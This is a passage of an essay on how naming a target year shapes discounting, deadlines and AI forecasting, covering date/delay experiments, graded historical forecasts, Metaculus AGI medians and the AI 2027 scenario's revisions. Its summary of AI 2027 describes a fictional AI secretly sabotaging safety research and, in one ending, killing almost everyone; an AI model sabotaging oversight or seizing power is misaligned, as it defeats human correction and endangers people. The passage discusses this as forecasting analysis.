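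In a fifth experiment, Read and colleagues adjusted the sums until each person found the two offers equally good. Someone who is indifferent between £900 and £1,000 three months later values the later sum at 90% of its face value, which compounds to 0.9⁴, or about 66%, over a full year. When participants saw delays, their yearly discount rate was higher for intervals that began soon than for those that began later, a pattern economists call hyperbolic discounting. When participants saw dates, the rate was roughly constant.

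This difference could matter for a long plan. Someone whose discount rate falls for more distant outcomes may want in 2026 to fund a programme in 2030, then want to postpone it when 2030 comes. A constant rate doesn't produce this change of mind. But the experiment questioned people only once, so it doesn't show that writing "2030" in a plan would make anyone stick to it.

Other researchers have found the same basic effect. *Discount Rates for Time versus Dates* (LeBoeuf, 2006) found in six experiments that consumers demanded more money to put off receiving income when the delay was given as a length of time than when it was given as a date. *Understanding the date–delay effect* (Ortiz Fernández, Parra Oller and Cruz Rambaud, 2025) confirmed this with a questionnaire for 155 university students in Spain.

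The effect is well established for small personal rewards, but 2040 is almost three times as far away as the longest delay in Read and colleagues' experiments. The students were also choosing between gains, while a regulator mostly gives something up now to prevent harm later. Institutions also have procedures that individuals lack. A finance ministry that discounts at 3% a year gets the same present value for a benefit in 2040 however the date is written. If the effect influences ministries at all, it probably does so before any calculation, when a minister decides by instinct whether a problem for 2040 deserves an analysis.

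### How much can happen by a date

A date may also change how much people expect to happen before it. In what they call a casual test, Read and colleagues told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 8 December that a 12-week-old baby weighed 13 pounds. Students asked to guess the baby's weight at 36 weeks said 29.3 pounds on average, while those asked to guess it for 5 May said 24.7. Read and colleagues thought the date might make the interval seem shorter, with less time for the baby to grow.

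The two descriptions don't quite match, though. The baby would have been 36 weeks old on about 25 May, so the students who saw a date had nearly three weeks less growth to allow for. At the other group's assumed growth rate, this explains about two pounds of the 4.6-pound gap.

If the rest of the gap is real, people might also expect less AI progress "by 2040" than "in the next fourteen years". A survey of AI researchers could easily test this by giving each wording to a random half of its respondents.

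### Why dates make people more patient

In *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, Bröder and Krauß (2026) tested whether a wait simply seems shorter when it is given as a date. Participants compared lengths of time, with no money involved. Someone taking part on 5 January might see "21 days" and "January 29" and have six seconds to pick the shorter. The right answer is 21 days, since 29 January is 24 days away.

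People tended to judge a date as closer than it was. In the first study, with 140 participants, the time until a date seemed about 17% shorter than the same time given in days. In the second, with 80, it seemed about 7% shorter. Bröder and Krauß trust the second estimate more, because the first study used only small differences that people found very hard to judge. In the second study, they also asked half of the participants to pick the longer period, which ruled out a habit of picking the date as the explanation.

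The experiments don't justify applying a 7% reduction to 2040. The longest delay was 284 days in the first study and 129 in the second. Bröder and Krauß also chose delays that ended within the calendar year, while every date in long-range AI forecasting falls beyond it. Even if the reduction did apply, fourteen years would feel like thirteen, which would hardly change a plan.

They leave open whether the shortening is large enough to explain the whole date/delay effect, and a rough calculation suggests that it isn't. Suppose students in the 2003 experiment felt the time between two dates as 7% shorter than it was. Using dates would then persuade only those with true discount rates between 30% and about 32.5% a year to wait. Students with lower rates would have waited anyway, and those with higher rates still wouldn't. Yet dates raised the share of patient choices by 32 percentage points compared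 with delays stated in months, and it's hard to believe that a third of the students had rates in such a narrow band. Even if the time felt 17% shorter, the band would reach only to about 37%.

*From Distance to Ambiguity Perception* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Behavioral Decision Making, suggests that the cause of the date/delay effect changes with the length of the delay. Its five experiments used delays of 15, 105 and 450 days, and the effect appeared at both short and long delays. Dates made the reward seem closer at 15 days but not at 450, when the effect depended instead on how vague the timing seemed. Most people can picture roughly when "15 days later" will be, but "450 days later" is harder to place.

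Read and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and doubted it. If people were impatient because a delay is vague, adding the exact date should have removed the impatience, and in the fourth experiment it didn't. The newer paper has the advantage of measuring perceived vagueness directly. But 450 days is less than a year and a quarter, and the same cause may not operate at fourteen years.

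If vagueness does matter at long range, it creates a problem for AI forecasts that it doesn't create for payments. When a bank promises £450 on 25 June, readers are right to treat the timing as definite because the bank has decided when it will pay. A forecaster who gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 is only estimating a probability, so readers who treat that year as equally definite will be more confident than the forecaster.

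### Deadlines on either side of New Year

A date can also serve as a deadline. Tu and Soman (2014), in *The Categorization of Time and Its Impact on Task Initiation*, studied how deadlines affect when people start a task. They theorize that people sort future dates into those that belong with the present and those that don't, and are more inclined to start a task if its deadline falls in the first group.

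A field experiment in rural India involved 295 male farmers. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How to Get Started on That Tricky Task*, they were offered a bonus for saving 5,000 rupees within six months, and could open a savings account on the spot or go to a bank branch later. Some heard about the offer in June 2010 and had until December, while others heard in July and had until January 2011. Although everyone had the same amount of time, farmers with a December deadline were more likely to open the account immediately. They were also more likely to reach the savings goal, according to Scientific American.

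One weakness of this design is that farmers received the offer in different months. They may have more cash or less field work in June than in July, and either could affect whether they open an account. An experiment with students helps address this because its boundary was the end of a month, not a year. Students whose deadline fell in early May were less willing to start immediately than others who had just as much time.

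*The Effect of Duration Markers on the Decision to Commence a Task* (2012), an earlier version of Tu and Soman's paper, compares two explanations. The first is that a deadline beyond New Year seems further away, which should be true for anybody's task, including a stranger's. The second is that a deadline in the current period puts people in a practical frame of mind, in which they stop weighing whether to do something and start working out how. This should affect only their own tasks. The experiments supported the second. Tu and Soman also tested deadlines in several periods and found that willingness to start dropped sharply just past the boundary instead of declining gradually with distance.

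The boundary can be artificial. In another of their studies, people remembered a deadline as closer if the researchers had shown it in the same colour as the current day. Someone who draws up a project timeline could therefore affect when colleagues begin by choosing where the colours change.

For a regulator, the relevant boundaries might be the end of a budget year, an election or the end of a decade. A project due in December 2040 lies beyond all of them. Moving the deadline to 2039 would probably not make anyone start sooner, but setting a separate, earlier deadline for the first piece of work might. For example, the secure testing facility takes 36 months to build and has to be ready by the end of 2030, which falls under a later budget and perhaps a later government. A deadline for choosing the site by the end of this budget year would fall under the current budget.

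This is a guess about institutions based on studies of farmers and students. Tu and Soman's participants knew exactly what they had to do, controlled whether they did it, and had a firm deadline. Staff preparing for AGI may disagree about what would help, depend on other departments for money, and suspect that the date will move. Budget years also matter for practical reasons, not just psychological ones. If a department loses its unspent money in March, its staff have a good reason to start before then.

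Starting sooner isn't always better either. A farmer loses very little by opening a savings account early, but a ministry that rushes to start before the budget closes may commit itself to the wrong facility.

### A missing experiment on planners

No published randomised experiment seems to have tested how a named year affects people who plan for advanced AI or hold budgets for it. The test on local officials comes closest, but it measured opinions about AI's effects, not plans or spending.

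Researchers could run such an experiment simply by giving every official the same full forecast, such as the invented one for AGI, under different headlines. One group would see "70% by 2040" and another "one in five by 2030". Both groups would then say when they would start a six-year safety programme and how much they would spend on it in the first year. Because the full forecast is identical, any systematic difference in start dates would come from the headline. A third group could see "70% within fourteen years", to test the date/delay effect over the length of time that AI planners care about.

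Finding enough officials would be harder. If one headline led 40% of them to start immediately and another led 50%, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few governments have that many people working on AI policy. Researchers could recruit officials who plan for other uncertain events, such as floods and pandemics, but would have to hope that they treat AI the same way.

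## How forecasts for named years have turned out

Officials deciding how far to trust a forecast such as "70% by 2040" can look at how earlier forecasts for named years turned out. The named year is a cut-off, and several that once seemed distant, including 2000 and 2020, have now passed.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Albright gave Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations to eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds, who independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo", for a remarkable forecast that had come true, to "What?", for one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed, meaning that their average rating fell within the top two grades. The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and business computers, while the worst included human hibernation and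 mining with nuclear explosives.

Other graders might have scored the forecasts higher, but probably not by much. The futurist Andy Hines went through the same list and found that 49 innovations had clearly occurred by the end of the century and another 25 had come close.

Whether 45% is a poor result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were, and they gave no probabilities for the hundred innovations on their main list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser estimated their minimum confidence from the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, so the most likely had odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. If they considered everything on the main list more likely than that, they expected at least 83 of the hundred innovations to occur, and 45 did. Muehlhauser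 concluded that they were hugely overconfident, but noted that they deny in the book that they were trying to predict the future.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Albright's explanation is that forecasters could extend trends already visible in 1967, as computing was steadily becoming cheaper and more capable.

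This is only mildly encouraging for AI. Forecasters can use price trends to predict when a computer of a given power will be affordable, but not what programmers will be able to make it do. In 1964, RAND's panel expected a machine to score above 150 on a printed IQ test by 1990, and no machine came close that year.

### Twenty years ahead and more

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army judged whether each technology existed and gave partial credit for near misses. A technology counted as existing if any developed country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one experimentally.

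The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright found the same pattern.

These scores may overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts that were too vague to assess, and they looked only at technologies that somebody had predicted, so failing to foresee an important weapon did not lower a forecaster's score. They consider this a serious limitation, because a country that fails to foresee a weapon may first encounter it when an enemy already has it.

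They also cite a 2013 review by Fye and others that found much lower success rates. In it, 38–39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more did.

The two reviews used different tests for a correct forecast. Fye's team graded point predictions, counting a forecast as correct only if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 was therefore correct if the event happened between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti graded cut-offs, accepting anything that existed by 2020, even if it had existed since 2001. The forecasts themselves also differed, but it seems much easier to say whether something will exist by a certain year than when it will arrive. This is a reason to prefer "70% by 2040" to "AGI in 2035".

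Unlike the two reviews, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) used probabilities. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities that borders would change or regions break away.

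The table shows their Brier scores. A Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The "base rate" columns show the score from using the average frequency of change as the forecast for every country, though nobody could have known that frequency beforehand.

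| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of this growth is automatic, because more countries change in 25 years than in five, so there is more to get wrong. Comparing the forecasters' error with that of a forecast based only on the base rate allows for this. On borders, their error was about two thirds as large at five and ten years but almost nine tenths as large at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage. The nuclear specialists' error was still only half as large at 25 years. On average, they had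 given a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear within that time and 9% to those that didn't.

So accuracy declines over time at a rate that depends on the subject, and it doesn't fall to nothing at a particular horizon. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and the samples were tiny. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. AGI is harder to forecast because it has never happened, so it has no base rate.

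The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Specialists gave averages of 5%, 11%, 29% and 40%. These answers are largely consistent with one another, because a constant yearly risk that adds up to 5% in 10 years would reach 12% in 25 years, 23% in 50 and 40% in 100. The others gave 13%, 18%, 30% and 42%, but a constant yearly risk that adds up to 13% in 10 years would reach 75% in 100.

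Forecasters may have expected the danger to fade, and averaging forecasts from people with different views also flattens the curve of cumulative risk. But people are known to underestimate how fast risk adds up over time. A forecaster who does this will give probabilities for 2030 and 2040 that are too close together, so a planner who needs both should check each one before relying on it.

### Why most old forecasts can't be graded

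In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined how accurate past forecasts had been over horizons of ten years or more, and found that very little can be learned from the historical record.

Vague wording is the first obstacle to judging these forecasts. RAND's panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Another forecast from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A judge would have to decide whether a machine that can only pass IQ tests has a high IQ. By contrast, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to check.

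Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but by then one of the two available sources covered only people aged 15 and over, and their figures differed anyway.

Even a clear set of hits and misses means little without the probabilities the forecaster assigned. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90%. The results should also be compared with how a simple method would have done on the same questions, which old studies rarely allow. Most of their organisers didn't plan to check the answers, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser also found many of these faults in the reviews by Albright and by Kott and Perconti.

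### AI forecasts: late on benchmarks, early on headlines

Newer studies of AI avoid several of these problems. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities for 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Thirty-eight of the questions had answers by 2025, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the scores.

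Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
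| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four such mistakes in the same direction are more worrying than one, which would prove little. But they aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to make all four.

The superforecasters and experts weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of at least thirty.

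Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the short-run questions. Individual forecasters in neither group beat a simple rule of predicting no change or one of extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

Other forecasts of AI benchmarks had also been too low. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in mid-2021 in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. AI reached 50.3% on MATH, a score the forecasters had considered very unlikely. Forecasters guessed too low again in a second contest for 2023, and machine-learning experts guessed even lower.

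Some forecasts in the expert surveys also soon looked too slow. In mid-2022, AI Impacts' respondents thought it would take years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. It could certainly write the essay, but whether it beat an expert depends on who is judging, so Muehlhauser's complaint about vagueness applies here too.

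Since then, progress on hard tests has sped up. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, fourteen months later. Governments often need longer than that to approve a testing laboratory.

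But other forecasts have named years that were too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of eleven and judged that only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were all too early, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

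Five predictions chosen because they drew attention are a poor sample. Still, the contrast is plausible, because raising a benchmark score takes only a better model, while replacing radiologists also requires hospitals to buy the system, regulators to approve it, and someone to accept the blame for its mistakes. That forecasters underestimated progress on mathematics tests is therefore not enough reason for a planner to move every other AI date earlier.

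### The questions that resolve first

Both sets of errors are also subject to selection bias, because most long-range questions about AI are still open and the ones with answers aren't a random sample.

Suppose someone forecasts 100 AI milestones and gives each the same probabilities as the invented AGI forecast, with a 20% chance by 2030 and a median at the end of 2035. If these probabilities are right, 20 milestones will have happened by the end of 2030, all at least five years before their median. A reviewer who looks only at those 20 will conclude that the forecaster's dates were too late every time. The other 80 would correct this impression, but they have no arrival dates yet.

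The Olympiad question is open to this bias because it asked when AI would win gold, and AI won early. Questions about a score on a fixed date are less prone to it because they can be scored whether progress is fast or slow. People also pick benchmarks such as FrontierMath as examples because AI solved them quickly.

Predictions like those in the ledger have the reverse bias, because the first point predictions to fail are those with the nearest dates. A prediction that AI will surpass every human by 2025 can be proved wrong on 1 January 2026, but one that names 2040 can't be shown to be too early until 2041.

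A fair review would pick a date, list every question asked, including those still unresolved, and compare how many of the events had happened by that date with how many forecasters had expected.

### A median that moved forty years

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be scored yet, but their revisions show how unsettled they are. Since August 2020, Metaculus, a forecasting website that tracks its users' accuracy, has hosted a question on when someone will announce the first general AI. The question's definition of general AI is demanding and includes skill with robots.

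The first row of the table comes from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*, and the next three come from successive versions of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The last two come from copies that the Longterm Wiki saved. The middle half runs from the date by which forecasters put the chance at 25% to the date by which they put it at 75%.

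| Time of forecast | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | |
| About late 2024 | November 2031 | June 2027 to April 2042 |
| About early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| About mid-2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | |

The Metaculus median moved about 40 years closer in about five years. That shift is almost three times the 14 years left until the end of 2040. A plan based on the median in 2020 would have treated 2040 as well before the forecast date.

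Since early 2025 the median has moved about two and a half years later. Most of that change can be explained without growing doubt among forecasters, because a median moves later whenever time passes without AGI. The early-2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by October 2026. If it dates from February 2025 and spread that chance evenly, 15 of those 25 percentage points had expired a year later. Removing them moves the median from April 2030 to about September 2032, the date Metaculus showed in March 2026. This calculation is rough, because the forecasters may have put less of the chance in the first few months.

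Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question with less demanding criteria, shows the same drift. Around the end of 2024, the median forecast was December 2026. By about October 2025, it had moved to October 2027, which was still two years away.

The probability of AGI by a fixed year has lately been much steadier than the median date. Linear interpolation between the dates in the table gives about a 72% chance of AGI by the end of 2040 for the forecasts made in late 2024 and mid-2025, and somewhat above 75% for the one between them. Over the same three forecasts, the median moved back and forth by about two years. In 2020, however, the same community must have put the chance for 2040 below 50%, and probably far below.

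Small movements in the median deserve little attention from planners. It moved seven months between 26 February and 15 March 2026, and a regulator that rewrote its schedule after every such change would get little done. But a regulator that last checked in 2020 would be planning around a date decades away from the current median.

### Forecasts from machines

Frequent revision used to take up a lot of experts' time, which AI has started to save. A professional forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. One such system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

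AI forecasters have quickly become more accurate. In February, Metaculus (2026) launched a running comparison called FutureEval and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. AI has since nearly caught up. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

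Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot in the individual rankings. Even a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

Other comparisons gave similar results. In September 2026 AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that no AI had won before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a tie on another benchmark, though the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

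A ministry could therefore ask an AI system every month for the probability of AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2040, along with its reasons. It could also vary the wording of the question, as the survey researchers did with people, to see how much the answers change. This would be useful even if the forecasts were no better than a competent person's.

The ministry can't learn from the contests whether the machine can forecast 2040 well. The 297 questions that Metaculus scored in spring 2026 all resolved between January and May of that year, and the 14 years to 2040 are more than thirty times as long. Over a few months, a forecaster can do well by reading the news carefully and assuming that most things will stay as they are. Tetlock and colleagues' results on borders show how much of a real advantage can disappear when the forecast horizon goes from ten years to 25.

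The 2022 tournament also gives no reason to assume that skill at short-run forecasting carries over to long-run forecasting. Participants who did best on the 38 resolved questions held much the same views about long-run risks as those who did worst, so their record so far can't show which of them to believe about the rest of the century.

Developers can already test changes to a forecasting bot without waiting for new questions to resolve, by rerunning it on past events with only older data. Testing a forecast 14 years ahead this way would require a model trained only on text from 2012 or earlier, because later text describes what happened. That model would have much less text to learn from.

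The remaining forecasts can't be checked until the years they name arrive. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%.

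## Two scenarios named after years: AI 2027 and AI 2040

Far more people have come across a year for advanced AI in the title of the story *AI 2027* than in forecasting tournaments. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released the story in April 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, about a million people visited the story's web page in the first few weeks, and video versions have had millions of views.

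In July 2026 the project released a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which uses the year in its title differently. *AI 2027* tells a story set in 2027 because its authors thought that was the most likely year for AGI. The year in *AI 2040* is a target, and the authors want governments to hold back superintelligence until then.

### A story set in the most likely year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By early 2027 its AI has almost fully automated coding, and China steals a copy. The AI then does more and more of the research to build its successors, and by December OpenBrain has superintelligence. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030.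 In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, which is enough to make the AI safe.

Work on AI 2027 began in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and that of Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster and co-author, was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, another co-author, wrote that the team kept the original date because it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely and because changing it "would be annoying". Lifland confirmed in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as the 80th percentile for speed, faster than about four in five of the futures the team considered possible.

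Choosing the most likely outcome works for a single date but not for a whole story. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will leave it out of a five-year story, yet the chance of it happening at least once in that time is 84%. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to avoid this mistake and thought afterwards that they should have included more surprises. They also had to choose specific details that they knew were unlikely. Lifland recalled giving the AI's final goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Even if AGI had been certain to arrive in 2027, the whole story would almost certainly not have come true.

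### How the forecast reached 2027

The argument for 2027 was that AI might fully automate coding by 2026 or early 2027, and that automated research might then produce AGI within a year.

For the first step, Lifland relied largely on METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The forecast released with *AI 2027* gave a 45% chance that this horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate, a 45% chance that each doubling would be quicker than the last, and a 10% chance of slower growth.

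Lifland expects doublings to get quicker mainly because AI should eventually outperform the best people at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. Long tasks may also have more in common with one another than short ones do. Someone who can plan and correct mistakes well enough to finish a 100-year task probably needs few new skills for a 500-year one.

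This choice strongly affects the date. Suppose, for example, that AI has a time horizon of one hour at the start of 2025 and needs to reach about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to automate coding. That takes 11 doublings. If each takes four months, AI gets there at the end of August 2028. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI gets there in April 2027, and its horizon becomes infinite about a year later. The project's models also track computing power and research effort, but they have the same weakness. Past data provide little evidence of how fast the doublings will shorten, which Lifland called one of the method's two biggest limitations. The other is that people disagree wildly about how capable an AI has to be to replace human coders.

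After publication, two outside critics found faults in the forecasting model. Lifland accepted some of their criticisms, corrected the model, and partly for that reason moved the AGI median from 2031 to 2033.

### Eight years of changing medians

The AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median AGI forecasts back to 2018 and Lifland's back to 2021. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, although some of the older forecasts used looser definitions. The table adds the project's later updates.

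| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* released) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
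| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | |

The first two figures are medians that the project estimated from Kokotajlo's forecasts for a horizon year, 2040. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by that year, and in early 2020 he gave a 40% chance. The project converted this change of ten percentage points into a change of about twenty years in the median. The exact medians are guesses, because the rest of each probability distribution is unknown.

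Both forecasters' medians changed much more before *AI 2027* was published than after. Lifland's fell by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, then rose by four years by the end of 2025. Kokotajlo's rose by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. Medians rise whenever time passes without AGI, but nine months would account for only a small part of Kokotajlo's increase. He wrote in November 2025 that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

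In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed direction in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moving their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had grown faster than they had expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that AI would need to handle only one-year tasks, not three-year ones, to replace human coders, a judgement he made after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 rather than a measurement of progress.

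By August, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave Lifland's median as January 2030. Their forecasts differed much more on when the chance would reach 90%, with Kokotajlo giving April 2030 and Lifland October 2070. Kokotajlo's August median for AGI comes from the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, where a reader quoted it from the project's website. The same reader noted that Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028.

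The August update also clarified that all the forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with nobody deliberately slowing it down. The authors campaign for a slowdown, so if they succeed, the years they named could pass without AGI even though the forecasts weren't wrong.

The latest update, from 10 November, brought the largest change since the story appeared. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Lifland's previous median for that milestone was about 2030. The six authors' estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so those at the top of the range have a median in 2027 again, while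 those at the bottom still have a later one.

They announced in their headline that the intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress driven by AI that improves itself, looked set to happen "in 2027 after all". But later that month, on the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research only "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and said it might take until 2028 or 2029. Someone who read only the headline could easily get the same impression that had caused the authors trouble earlier in the year.

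### How newspapers turned a revision into a retreat

On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the introduction of AI 2027: "2027 was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication". They also wrote that their medians had been somewhat later and that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive.

At the end of December the project published a new forecasting model. Despite the note, several newspapers reported in January that Kokotajlo was backing away from an earlier prediction. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline" and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence.

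The AI Futures Project replied that the coverage contained three errors. Some reports implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old modal year with a median from the new model. Several also attributed the model's output to Kokotajlo, although the website used Lifland's assumptions by default. The 2034 figure seems to have come from those defaults.

| What is compared | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
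|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | End of 2030 |
| The newspapers' comparison | 2027 | 2034 |

On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by one to three years, not seven. The authors accepted some of the blame, acknowledging that they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or their new modal year. They changed the website to use Kokotajlo's assumptions by default.

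The mistake persisted until at least 12 October 2026, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had gone from 2027 to 2034. The January reports had at least attached 2034 to superintelligence, a higher bar. Kokotajlo's actual median for AGI when Voss wrote was November 2028, so a planner who relied on the article would have expected over five more years to prepare than that median implied. Less than a month later, the project was forecasting automated AI research in 2027.

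Subtracting one median forecast date from another can give a misleading estimate of the time between two events, even when both medians are accurate. In early 2026, Lifland's median was 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AGI, but Lifland's median for the gap between them was about 1.25 years. The wait for an automated coder and the wait from then to AGI could each last decades, and with distributions this lopsided, the median total wait is longer than the sum of the two medians. A regulator that planned to act when an automated coder arrived and subtracted the published dates would have expected three years of warning, more than twice Lifland's median.

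### Was the title a mistake?

Some sympathetic readers worried in 2025 that the public would stop listening if 2027 passed without superintelligence, and wished the authors had warned of this more visibly. They were right about the danger, but it came sooner than they expected. A revised forecast prompted the January reports a year before 2027 began.

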